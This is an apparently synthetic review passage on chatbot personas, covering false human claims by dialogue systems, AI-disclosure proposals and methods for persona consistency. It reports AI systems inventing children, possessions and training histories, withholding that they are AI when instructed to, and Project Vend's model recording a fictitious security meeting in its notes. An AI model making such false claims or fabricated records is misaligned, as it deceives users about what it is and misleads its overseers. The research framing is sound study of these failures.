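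Consistency is a weaker reason than engagement for giving a model a human persona, because a fixed character doesn't have to be human. "I help people plan trips" is no harder to stay consistent with than "I have two dogs". BlenderBot had difficulty because it had learned to speak as a person, and a few sentences of persona did not reliably override this.

Abercrombie and colleagues object to many human-like features of dialogue systems besides false biographies. They argue that people attribute human qualities to machines mostly without thinking, in response to cues such as names, voices, preferences and life stories. Users may then rely too heavily on what the system tells them, or become attached to something that can't return the feeling. If the response is automatic, knowing that the speaker is a machine only partly protects users. Abercrombie and colleagues even criticize a chatbot that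 says it has no body or personal experiences, because it still calls itself "I". They would prefer that it refer to language models in the third person.

Some human-like language is useful, however, so treating all of it as one problem seems too broad. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of expression in 395 outputs that people had described as human-like or harmful. An admission of uncertainty may sound human, but it also warns the user that an answer could be wrong. A model that invents a child when asked for parenting advice gives the user no such help and presents made-up experience as evidence.

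*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wording affects what users perceive. In the experiment, 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first version was instructed to behave in human-like ways often, and the second rarely. Users rated the first 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. This supports one step in the critics' argument, but the two versions differed in many ways at once, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone was misled or harmed.

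Gros and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are "missing the point" because many chatbots are meant to seem human. They answer that about 70% of ordinary chat and 55% of persona sentences are already possible for a machine, so most of what users want from a conversation doesn't require false claims. They also acknowledge that researchers need better evidence about when such claims do harm. Much of the disagreement is about whether the user knows that the character is invented and has chosen to talk to it. People who open a role-playing app have agreed to a fiction, unlike people who ask a parents' group for advice.

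### Disclosure, fiction and personas for machines

The most direct remedy is to forbid the claims, as DeepMind's researchers did with their chatbot Sparrow in 2022. DeVrio and colleagues summarise its four rules as "no body, no relationships, no opinions or emotions, not human". Such rules suit an assistant, but they would prevent a chatbot from playing most fictional characters.

Another approach is to make the fiction obvious, as when LaMDA spoke as Mount Everest. The fiction isn't obvious with a realistic human character, so some companies, such as the role-playing service Character.AI, add a notice on the screen. Users may overlook the notice, and it can't be shown on a phone call.

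In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose that a chatbot may stay in character until someone asks directly whether it is human or an AI, and must then tell the truth. They distinguish the system's identity from the role it is playing, so "Are you a human?" requires a truthful answer, but a chatbot may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?" They rejected a fixed code word that would always reveal an AI, partly because inexperienced users would not know it and attackers would know exactly what to suppress.

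This compromise preserves role-play, but it lets models claim invented relatives and possessions until the user becomes suspicious. It also requires models to break character reliably, and most don't. Gausen and colleagues tested six models in text, asking each one 20 versions of the question under 35 different sets of instructions and running each combination ten times.

When acting as ordinary assistants, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When the instructions only assigned a role, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. When the instructions also told the model not to say that it was an AI, every model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to those instructions left the rate under 25%. The test covered only the first reply, so it doesn't show what happens if a user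 keeps asking.

Laws in the European Union and California require AI systems to identify themselves in some circumstances. Gausen and colleagues point out that these laws give little guidance on what reliable disclosure should look like during a conversation. California's law makes it illegal for a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote, so it might not cover a chatbot that invents a daughter to keep a conversation going.

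Another option is to change the training data so that the model is truthful about itself by default. Gros and colleagues recommend that crowdworkers who write example dialogues be told they are playing a machine. People who rate replies should also know that the speaker is an AI. Otherwise they may reward a moving story about a grandmother as good conversation, and the model will learn to tell more such stories.

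### Human-like claims in newer models

Assistant training appears to have made false biographies less common, but it is unclear by how much. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four assistants released in 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Each assistant had 960 five-turn conversations with a language model playing the user. Three other models judged whether the assistant's messages contained human-like behaviours such as claims to a personal history, relationships, a body or physical sensations.

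The opening messages invited such claims. For example, one user who felt burnt out asked what the assistant had enjoyed most as a child. Even so, the most frequent behaviours were building a relationship with the user, through empathy and validation for example, and using words like "I" and "my". Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers train assistants to be friendly but to avoid mentioning a family or childhood. They did not examine the training, so this is a guess based on the results.

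The older kind of claim still appeared. When a user described feeling anxious at parties, one assistant said that it found deep breaths helpful in such situations and sometimes stepped outside for a few minutes when things became overwhelming. The advice is reasonable, but the assistant cannot have had the experiences it described.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came in the second turn or later, so a single question would have missed much of this behaviour. An assistant that made a human-like claim was more likely to make another in its next reply, and the effect was strongest for the rarer claims about bodies and inner states. The assistant may have been continuing a character it had begun to play, or some conversations may have kept to subjects that prompted such claims. The conversations were also only five turns long, and the simulated user may not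 have behaved like a real one.

Current assistants can still tell false life stories when given a human role. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, assigned four professional roles to 16 open-weight models and asked four questions about their expertise, starting with how they had acquired their knowledge. The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of their answers when they had no role or were told that they were AI assistants, but in 36.2% when they had a professional role. Some of the models playing a neurosurgeon described medical school and surgical training.

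The instructions were partly responsible, because they gave the neurosurgeon persona 25 years of experience. Diep also measured only whether the model acknowledged being an AI, so an answer that didn't do so didn't necessarily contain an invented career. Disclosure differed greatly by role. On the first question, the financial adviser persona disclosed being an AI 35.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the neurosurgeon.

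In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role but changed the instructions. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The models could evidently describe themselves truthfully, but the role seems to have kept many of them from doing so. BlenderBot, by contrast, usually claimed to be human when it had no instructions to the contrary, and often did so even when it had them.

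### An invented child and a blue blazer

In April 2024, a parent in a large New York Facebook group asked about school programmes for children who are both gifted and disabled. Meta's AI assistant replied that it had such a child, who attended a particular public school in the city, 404 Media reported in *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*. When members challenged it, it apologised and wrote, "I'm just a large language model, I don't have experiences or children", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

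The same story reports that someone asked for certain items in a group near Boston where people give away unwanted things. An hour later, Meta's assistant offered a used camera and an "almost-new" portable air conditioner that it claimed never to have used, but neither item existed. Facebook's help page said the assistant would answer a question in a group if nobody else had done so within an hour. The model was therefore replying where a member with a child or a spare air conditioner normally would. Meta said the technology was new and might not always give the intended response.

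Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing stock, setting prices and answering customers. On 31 March 2025, the model invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment. It then claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon, to sign a contract.

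The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it couldn't wear clothes, it repeatedly tried to email the company's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place, in which it supposedly learned that someone had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, it went back to normal.

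The model's instructions described it as a digital agent, but also as the owner of a vending machine with a "home office", terms that usually apply to people. Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode or how the model recovered.

Neither case by itself shows that forum data was the cause. The invented child closely resembles a forum reply, but the question asked for personal experience, and Meta's model was also trained on many other kinds of text in which parents talk about their children. The shopkeeper's story came after weeks of continuous work and could have drawn on fiction as easily as on forum posts. Designers can also include such claims deliberately. A 2021 survey of voice assistants, cited by Abercrombie and colleagues, found that a quarter of their responses included claims to human abilities or activities, such as having a family, eating or crying. Companies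 wrote many of those assistants' replies by hand.

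## Giving the model a persona to follow

Next-utterance training normally leaves out who wrote each reply, so an obvious remedy is to add the author to the input. The model then learns $p(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}, z)$ for a known author $z$, instead of averaging over everyone who might have replied. Researchers have supplied $z$ as a vector learned for each user and as a few sentences in plain English.

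### A learned vector for each user

Li and colleagues gave each Twitter user in their data a vector $v_i$. Their network was an LSTM, which writes a reply one word at a time and carries a summary $h_{t-1}$ from each step to the next. An ordinary LSTM combines this summary with a vector $e_t$ for the current word. The persona version adds the user's vector, so the combined input is $x_t = (h_{t-1}, e_t, v_i)$. From this input, the network computes four quantities:

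$$i_t = \sigma(W_1 x_t), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_2 x_t), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_3 x_t), \quad l_t = \tanh(W_4 x_t)$$

Here $W_1$ to $W_4$ are matrices of learned weights, $\sigma$ maps numbers to the range from 0 to 1, and $l_t$ is new content the network could store. The other three outputs control how much of that content the network stores ($i_t$), how much old content it keeps ($f_t$) and how much it passes on ($o_t$). Since $v_i$ enters at every step, it can influence every word of the reply.

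Training adjusts the users' vectors, along with the rest of the network, to make each user's real replies more probable, without any labels for age or home town. Users who write alike end up with similar vectors, so the network can apply what it learns from one user's replies to another. Suppose two users both sound British, and one of them once answered "in the UK" when someone asked where he lived. The network will tend to give a similar answer for the other, even if he was never asked. This fills many gaps, since most people never state most facts about themselves, but the answer is still a guess and will be wrong for a British writer who lives in Spain.

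To test consistency, Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree. One pair asked which country and which city the speaker lived in, and another asked whether the speaker was vegan or vegetarian and whether they ate beef. The researchers collected answers to each pair for 20 randomly chosen users, which gave 480 pairs of answers. Five judges compared these with answers from a model without user vectors.

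Leaving out ties, the judges favoured the persona model in 56.7% of cases. Most of these preferences were slight. The judges found the persona model clearly more consistent in only 6.1% of cases, compared with 1.6% for the baseline. Li and colleagues call their gains "not spectacular". They point out that the baseline was hard to beat because it gave the consensus answer of some 70,000 users. A consensus answer such as "I'm not pregnant" will seldom conflict with anything else the model says.

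Two of the simulated users show how uneven the results were. One said he was from England, lived in London and had studied business, no matter how the question was worded. The other said he lived in Jakarta and in Indonesia, which is consistent, but he also said he was from England, named both business and psychology as his subject, and gave two different ages. When a vector holds little information about a fact, the model seems to fall back on the general population's answers.

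Another version combined the vectors of the speaker and the listener, so that a character could talk differently to different people. Li and colleagues trained it on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. It sometimes addressed the listener by name, but its perplexity was 25.0, hardly better than the 25.4 with the speaker's vector alone.

Learned vectors also have a practical drawback. A developer can't write one for a new character, or read one to check what it contains.

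### Characters described in sentences

Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, described characters in words instead. For their dataset, PersonaChat, crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. The example they received was a vegetarian who liked swimming and Maroon 5, had a father who used to work for Ford, and had just started a job in advertising design. The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona, and asked them to get to know each other in character. This produced 10,907 dialogues containing 162,064 utterances.

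Workers could have repeated their persona sentences, making the replies too easy to predict, so software rejected messages that copied them. To create a harder test, other workers reworded each persona, so that "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".

One of the models, a profile memory network, compares the conversation with each persona sentence. If $q$ is a vector for the conversation and $p_i$ a vector for sentence $i$, then

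$$s_i = \text{softmax}(\text{sim}(q, p_i)), \qquad q^{+} = q + \sum_i s_i\, p_i$$

The weights $s_i$ add up to one, and the most relevant sentences get the most weight. If the user asks about pets, "I have two dogs" should count for more than "My favourite colour is blue". The model then chooses the candidate reply most similar to $q^{+}$.

This model picked the true reply from 20 candidates 31.8% of the time without a persona, 50.9% with the original persona, and 35.4% with a rewritten one. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from words shared by the persona and the reply. A simpler model that wrote its own replies got worse when the persona was placed before the conversation, with its perplexity rising from 38.1 to 40.5.

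People also chatted with the models and rated them from 1 to 5. Afterwards they saw two personas and guessed which one their partner had been playing.

| Speaker | Persona given? | Consistency | Engagingness | Persona guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes replies | No | 2.98 | 3.18 | 51% |
| Model that writes replies | Yes | 3.14 | 3.13 | 72% |
| Model that chooses replies | No | 3.36 | 3.88 | 59% |
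| Model that chooses replies | Yes | 3.44 | 3.50 | 81% |
| Person | Yes | 4.36 | 4.25 | 95% |

The persona sentences clearly made the characters easier to recognise. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the sentences made the models more consistent, but the evidence for this is weak. Each row covers 100 conversations, and the consistency ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3, so gains of 0.08 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance. Training data mattered far more. A reply-choosing model of the same general design, trained on film subtitles, scored 2.06 for consistency, compared with 3.36 for the one trained on PersonaChat and given no persona.

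### Personas from Reddit users' own comments

PersonaChat has few characters, and all of them are invented. Mazaré, Humeau and colleagues (2018), in *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents*, took personas from real people by searching 1.7 billion Reddit comments. They gathered everything a user had written, split it into sentences, and kept those that met four rules:

- between 4 and 20 words or punctuation marks
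- the word "I" or "my"
- at least one verb
- at least one noun, pronoun or adjective

Up to 100 such sentences, chosen at random, formed the user's persona. This produced 5 million personas and 700 million dialogues without manual labeling. Each dialogue was one comment and its reply. The researchers drew the personas only from training data, so a persona could not contain the reply that the model had to find.

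They then tested how often a model could pick the true reply from 100 candidates, and varied whose sentences it received.

| Sentences given to the model | Hits@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 69.1% |
| 20 "I" or "my" sentences by the reply's author | 71.3% |
| 100 "I" or "my" sentences by the reply's author | 74.4% |
| 100 random sentences by the reply's author | 73.8% |
| 100 random sentences from the whole dataset | 66.9% |

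The model did worse with sentences by random people than with no persona, so the gain depends on who wrote the sentences, not just on having more text. But randomly chosen sentences by the author helped almost as much as first-person ones, so much of the benefit may come from the author's usual subjects and style. Someone who has posted a hundred times about football will probably mention it again, and a model can use this without learning where the person lives.

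Some of the model's choices suggest the same thing. Given the single persona sentence "I was born in London" and asked where it came from, it chose a reply by someone from London who was studying in Scotland. Given "I am a doctor" and asked what it did, it chose "I am a sleep and respiratory therapist", which is a related but usually different job.

### What a prediction score leaves out

A hits@1 test can miss contradictions because its wrong candidates are chosen at random. Suppose a persona includes the line "I have two dogs" and the true reply is "Just walking the dogs before work." If the other 99 candidates are about tax, films and football, the model can pick the true reply just by matching the word "dogs". "I've never had a dog" would match almost as well, but a random list is unlikely to include it. Welleck and colleagues found that persona-conditioned models often chose contradictory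 replies when the list did include them.

Perplexity has a similar weakness because it averages over every token, and a contradiction may depend on only one. In a ten-token reply, for example, only one token, the number of dogs, might depend on the persona. If a new model raises the probability of each of the other nine tokens by 5% but lowers the probability of the correct number from 0.5 to 0.4, perplexity still improves by about 2%, even though the model is more likely to get the number of dogs wrong.

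### Questions the persona does not answer

A persona of a few sentences leaves out most facts about a character's life. In one PersonaChat conversation, a worker was playing a character who liked skiing, had been to Mexico four times that year and had a wife who no longer liked them. When the partner asked about children, which the persona didn't mention, the worker improvised and said there were none at the moment. A person can remember such an answer, but a model has to identify it later in the conversation and follow it as strictly as the persona.

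*Improving Personality Consistency in Conversation by Persona Extending* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model that contradicted itself despite having a persona. The persona was someone with two cats and a cabin by a lake who liked blue and had a passion for kayaking. When asked about its family, the model said it was the grandfather of four children. When asked again, it said it might be single all its life. Neither answer conflicts with the persona sentences, so checking the answers against those sentences alone would miss the contradiction.

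Their remedy finds an extra persona sentence before the model replies. It searches a larger collection and gives each candidate the score

$$S = 0.75\,r + 0.25\,(1 - c) + 0.10\,e$$

where $r$ is the candidate's relevance to the question, $c$ is its strongest conflict with any existing persona sentence, and $e$ is the strongest degree to which an existing sentence implies it. To test this, Liu and colleagues took 1,595 exchanges in which someone asked a personal question, and deleted the persona sentences that would have helped to answer it. Human judges found 59% of the retrieved sentences relevant. Compared with choosing by relevance alone, checking for conflicts lowered an automatic conflict score for the final replies from 0.304 to 0.214.

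Liu and colleagues tested one question at a time and left longer conversations to future work. Unless the system saves each new fact, it could retrieve a different one the next time it is asked about family. A new fact can also leave out details that models then fill in differently. After the system retrieved "I'm married" for one character, one model mentioned a wife and another a husband.

Longer personas would help, but Roller and colleagues doubted that they were a satisfactory solution. They gave BlenderBot only two persona sentences and wrote that these "would need to be much more detailed to cover all possible cases". Forum histories don't reliably supply that detail. In *Personalized Response Generation via Generative Split Memory Network*, Wu, Ma and Yang extracted personal details from the comments of 301,243 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in a year. They found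 a place of residence for only 39.1% of these users and pets for 29.1%.

Real authors are also inconsistent. Mazaré and colleagues warn that one user may write contradictory statements, and that their rules also pick up passing moods such as "I am feeling happy today". A comment history can cover several years, during which a person may move house or lose a dog. A persona taken from it could contain two home towns, each correct when it was written.

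### Why a model can ignore its persona

A model can contradict its persona even when the persona is complete and consistent. Under the usual training loss, the persona sentences are more context, like earlier turns, so the model learns to use them only as far as they help predict what people wrote.

Persona sentences help little with most replies. *MoCoRP* (Lee, Choi and Lee, 2025) used an NLI classifier to compare the persona sentences in ConvAI2 with the replies, and found that 84% of the pairs were neutral. At that rate, if a persona has five sentences, fewer than one on average would be relevant to a given reply. Contradictions were very rare, so the data gives a model hardly any examples of what to avoid.

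Roller and colleagues had BlenderBot talk to itself with and without persona lines, and asked judges which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. The version with a persona won slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Roller and colleagues did not ask the judges whether the bot had kept to its persona, so the experiment measured engagingness but not consistency. They suggested adding that question in future.

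When Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA, crowdworkers marked a reply as role-consistent if it looked like something an agent in the assigned role would say. The researchers had LaMDA play Mount Everest, which they set up with a single greeting, and a music recommender, which they set up with several example messages. They also tested the model before fine-tuning.

| Role | Version | Role-consistent | Helpful |
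|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | Before fine-tuning | 85% | 18% |
| Mount Everest | LaMDA | 91% | 65% |
| Music recommender | Before fine-tuning | 84% | 31% |
| Music recommender | LaMDA | 89% | 57% |

A line or two of context was enough to keep even the untuned model in role most of the time. Fine-tuning made the replies much more helpful, but its effect on role consistency is uncertain because the test had 600 turns in total, and a gap of five or six points amounts to at most about nine replies per role.

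Thoppilan and colleagues suspect that LaMDA sometimes broke character because the greeting could not fully outweigh its training data, which mostly shows "people acting as people (and not as mountains)". The test was also easier to pass than a test of personal facts, because two replies that gave the mountain different childhood memories might both sound like Mount Everest.

### Teaching a model how persona and reply relate

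*MoCoRP* adds a training signal about the relation between each persona sentence and the reply, which the ordinary loss lacks. An NLI classifier labels every such pair in the training data as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The dialogue model, a version of BART, then learns to predict these labels from the persona and the conversation, before it writes the reply. It averages its predictions into a single vector and adds that to the starting point of the reply. After training, the model uses its own predictions and doesn't need the classifier.

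The main measure of success was a consistency score. For a reply $\hat{r}$ and persona sentences $p_1$ to $p_k$,

$$C(\hat{r}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{NLI}(\hat{r}, p_i)$$

where each comparison counts 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. On ConvAI2, the average score rose from 15.04 for ordinary BART to about 16 (the published scores appear to be multiplied by 100). Hits@1 barely changed, going from 90.45% to between 90.51% and 90.68%.

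This is a small gain, and it may not mean fewer contradictions. A model can raise $C$ by mentioning its persona more often, even if it contradicts the persona as much as before. The same classifier supplied the training labels and scored the results, which favours a model that has learned the classifier's biases. In a separate check of 100 replies, GPT-4o scored persona use at 0.49 out of 1 for MoCoRP, 0.47 for BART and 0.46 for human-written replies. MoCoRP's score above the human one suggests that it brings up its persona readily, but doesn't show that it avoids contradicting it.

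Lee and colleagues also adapted the method for larger language models. One model drafts a reply, the classifier labels each persona sentence against the draft, and a second model writes the final reply using those labels. After the full training, $C$ rose from 17.35 to 17.78 with Llama 3 and from 18.57 to 18.62 with Mistral, but fell from 21.20 to 20.70 with Qwen2. Training the models to prefer the true reply to a random one had a larger effect and needed no labels for the relation.

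### Personas in prompts

Developers now usually give a language model its persona in a written instruction. The model has already learned to follow instructions, so it needs no training on persona data. The PersonaGym benchmark tests models with 200 personas and 10,000 questions. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports PersonaGym scores for ten models, ranging from 3.64 out of 5 for Claude 3 Haiku to 4.51 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1 tied with a small Llama 3 model despite being far more capable, so either playing a described character takes little capability or the benchmark can't distinguish good models from mediocre ones.

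Kim and colleagues criticized earlier tests for asking separate questions, because a model can look up its persona afresh for each one and score well despite contradicting itself. In their own interviews, the three best groups of characters all used prompts or retrieved text, and the two worst came from models fine-tuned for personas. But the prompted characters all ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the fine-tuned ones used other models, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning is harmful.

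Prompted models also have trouble with characters who hold unexpected views. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because of worries about the electricity grid. The researchers gave three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the backstories of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers. With the backstory alone, the models were right 27–29% of the time. The researchers' method, which trains small additional components to represent the persona, raised this to 38–41%.

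Some of those errors are unavoidable because a backstory doesn't determine what a person thinks about every issue. But on political questions, all three models scored exactly 13.8% with the backstory alone, which would be unlikely if each were using the details of the individual stories. Chu and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to give generic answers. If they are right, the problem resembles the 2016 Twitter model's consensus replies, although here the model has been told who is speaking.

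Prompted personas can cause problems even when the model follows them. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on the same tasks with and without a persona. With a persona, the models gave more expert detail, but every model got worse at following instructions exactly, by 17 to 30 percentage points. The models also more often added specific claims about the real world that nothing in the task supported. A chatbot has to stay consistent with each detail it invents, and *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found that models followed their personas less closely as conversations went on.

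## Filtering candidate replies before one is sent

A developer can also leave the dialogue model unchanged and use a second program to re-rank its candidate replies before one is sent, as Shuster and colleagues did to prevent mistaken identity. To prevent contradictions, developers usually use a contradiction detector, which lowers the scores of candidates that conflict with the persona or the conversation. The chatbot then sends the candidate with the highest score.

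### A penalty for contradicting the persona

Welleck and colleagues re-ranked replies with their Dialogue NLI classifier, which compares each candidate with every persona sentence. If it finds no contradiction, the candidate's contradiction score $c_i$ is 0. Otherwise $c_i$ is the classifier's confidence in the contradiction it is surest of. The new score is

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i$$

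where $s_i$ is the dialogue model's score for candidate $i$, $s_1$ is the best score and $s_k$ is the $k$-th best. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ and a fully confident classifier, a contradictory top reply drops level with the $k$-th candidate. Welleck and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 10$.

In one example, the persona included "i love country music", but the dialogue model's two highest-scoring replies expressed a dislike of it. If we use $k = 5$ to keep the calculation short, and the classifier assigns both contradictions a probability of 1, the penalty is 0.261 − 0.142 = 0.119.

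| Candidate | Original score | $c_i$ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes. i do not like country though." | 0.261 | 1 | 0.142 |
| "i hate country music. you?" | 0.203 | 1 | 0.084 |
| "do you like country music?" | 0.185 | 0 | 0.185 |
| "i really like country. do you have any pets?" | 0.149 | 0 | 0.149 |
| "cool, what is your favorite type of music? mine is country." | 0.142 | 0 | 0.142 |

The third-ranked reply, a question, moves to the top. If the classifier had been only 60% confident that the first reply contradicted the persona, that reply would have kept a score of 0.190 and the chatbot would still have sent it. The rule also checks candidates only against the persona, so the chatbot can still contradict its earlier replies.

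### Results by kind of claim

Welleck and colleagues tested the rule on lists of replies designed to provoke contradictions. Each list contained the true reply, ten replies that agreed with the persona, ten that contradicted it and ten chosen at random. Ordinary lists would contain far fewer contradictions, so the error rates below don't measure how often a chatbot contradicts its persona in normal use.

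| Kind of claim | Contradictory reply ranked first, before | After | True reply ranked first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessions | 32.5% | 9.0% | 30.2% | 37.3% |
| Likes | 17.6% | 4.1% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| Attributes | 8.0% | 5.7% | 35.2% | 36.4% |

Possessions had the highest error rate. A random pick from the 31 replies would be contradictory 32% of the time, so the original model was no better than chance at avoiding contradictions about possessions. This may be because "I have a dog" and "I do not have a dog" share most of their words, whereas contradictory attributes often use different words, such as "tall" and "short". Re-ranking removed about three quarters of the errors for possessions and likes but less than a third for attributes.

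People also held 100 conversations with each version of the model. They marked 23% of its replies as contradictory without re-ranking and 19% with it. After adjusting for how strict each judge was, the figures were 25% and 16%. The adjusted figures had standard deviations of six to eight percentage points, so this evidence is weaker than the results on the prepared lists.

### Wrong answers and empty ones

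A filter can prevent a contradiction by choosing a reply that avoids the subject. *Profile Consistency Identification for Open-domain Dialogue Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happened with profiles from the Chinese social network Weibo. The system retrieved 20 candidate replies to each message, and a classifier ranked those that matched the profile first, those that revealed nothing about the speaker second, and contradictory ones last. For each kind of profile fact, people judged the top-ranked replies to 100 messages.

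| Fact in the profile | Contradicts it, before → after | Matches it | Reveals nothing about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 33% → 11% | 10% → 11% | 57% → 78% |
| Star sign | 20% → 6% | 22% → 30% | 58% → 64% |
| Gender | 9% → 9% | 56% → 57% | 35% → 34% |

For location, nearly all the improvement came from replies that didn't reveal where the speaker lived. Few of the retrieved replies were likely to mention the right place, so the classifier had few correct answers to promote. An uninformative reply is usually better than a false one, but a user who wants to know where the character lives still gets no answer. Kim and colleagues penalise this kind of evasion in *PICon*.

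### BlenderBot with the DECODE detector

Nie and colleagues used their DECODE detector to re-rank replies generated by the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. The test conversations came from logs in which half the sampled bot replies were contradictions, so contradiction rates were high before re-ranking. The researchers counted contradictions in the new replies using both the detector and human judges.

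| How the model wrote its candidates | Detector's count, before → after | Human count, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% → 22.7% | 38.3% → 32.0% |
| Top-k sampling | 29.0% → 1.1% | 31.8% → 25.6% |

Top-k sampling draws each token from the $k$ most probable ones, in this case 40. Re-ranking the samples with the detector almost eliminated the contradictions it flagged, but people still found contradictions in a quarter of replies. When the most probable of 20 samples was sent instead, as Meena did, without a detector, people found contradictions in 29.0% of replies, only 3.4 percentage points more.

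The detector's count of contradictions is misleading because the same detector selected the replies. If it misses a contradiction during selection, it also misses it when counting. Nie and colleagues warned that this would make the figures too optimistic.

The effect is largest when most candidates are contradictory. Suppose that at a difficult point in a conversation, 90 of 100 candidates contradict something said earlier. With the recall (74.3%) and false-alarm rate (10.5%) from Nie and colleagues' logs, the detector would accept about 23 of those 90 and 9 of the 10 good ones. A reply drawn from these 32 would have a 72% chance of being contradictory.

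At an easy point, where only 5 of the 100 candidates are contradictory, the same filter would reduce the risk of sending a contradictory reply from 5% to about 1.5%. If a third of the test conversations were difficult and the rest easy, the true contradiction rate would fall from 33% to 25%. This is close to what the human judges found, although other mixtures could give a similar result.

### When every candidate is wrong

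Re-ranking worked poorly with beam search because the candidates were too similar. Nie and colleagues found that when the top reply contradicted an earlier one, many of the other candidates were slight rewordings of that top reply. *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018) points out that beam search can miss many good replies for this reason.

Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, measured how often a model's list of candidate replies contains no acceptable one. They gave models short exchanges, such as one in which the model had supposedly said it was in North Carolina and the other speaker then asked either "Are you in North Carolina?" or "Aren't you in South Carolina?" They made 2,000 exchanges with each kind of question and used a classifier to label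 each candidate answer as yes or no.

With beam search, all ten of BlenderBot's candidates were wrong for 14% of the questions that needed a yes and 23% of those that needed a no. Even a perfect detector could not have found a consistent reply in those lists. About 43% of all candidates for the questions that needed a no were wrong. If errors had been independent across candidates, all ten would have been wrong in only about one list in 4,000.

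More varied candidates help, but they also give the detector more contradictions to catch. Nucleus sampling draws each token from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a set total. With this method, fewer than 1% of BlenderBot's lists contained only wrong answers. But for questions whose correct answer was no, more than half the candidates in the remaining lists were wrong. A perfect detector would do well with such lists, but an imperfect one has more chances to let a contradiction through.

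### Imagining a listener

Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, tried to prevent contradictions without a separate classifier. They first used 542 of Welleck and colleagues' lists to test three models that received persona sentences as input. All three models ranked a contradictory reply first more often (42–47% of the time) than the true reply (8–19%). Random choice would have put a contradictory reply first only 32% of the time.

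One persona described a blonde girl with short hair, but the model's preferred reply was that its hair was brown. It gave "brown" a perplexity of 17 in that reply, compared with 462 for "blonde" in the true reply. In this case, the model seems to have followed what people commonly say about their hair and made little use of its persona.

The remedy uses the Rational Speech Acts framework, a theory in which speakers choose words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. Before each token, the method simulates a listener who has to guess which of three personas the speaker has. One is the real persona and the other two are distractors taken from other conversations. Let $S_0(u \mid i)$ be the probability that the ordinary model gives to token $u$ with persona $i$, after the conversation and the reply so far. If $p(i)$ is the listener's belief in persona $i$ before the token, the belief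 afterwards is

$$L(i \mid u) = \frac{S_0(u \mid i)^{\beta}\,p(i)}{\sum_j S_0(u \mid j)^{\beta}\,p(j)}$$

The model then chooses its next token using

$$S_1(u \mid i) \propto S_0(u \mid i)\,L(i \mid u)^{\alpha}$$

where $i$ is now the real persona. The constant $\beta$ controls how much the newest token changes the listener's belief, and $\alpha$ controls how much that belief affects the choice of token. The listener starts with equal belief in all three personas, and the belief after each token becomes the starting point for the next.

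Suppose the ordinary model gives "brown" a probability of 0.3 with any of the personas. It gives "blonde" 0.1 with the real persona and 0.02 with each of the two distractors. "Brown" doesn't distinguish between the personas, so the listener's belief in the real one stays at 1/3, while "blonde" raises it to 0.1/0.14, or 0.71. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, "brown" scores 0.3 × (1/3)² = 0.033 and "blonde" scores 0.1 × 0.71² = 0.051, so the model now ranks "blonde" higher. With $\alpha = 1$, it would still rank "brown" higher.

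The table shows how often each model ranked a contradictory reply first. ControlSeq2Seq and TransferTransfo are earlier persona-conditioned models. The classifier column gives the results with a re-ranker like the one Welleck and colleagues used.

| Model | Ordinary | Imagined listener | Classifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | 46.3% | 24.5% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| TransferTransfo | 46.5% | 19.7% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
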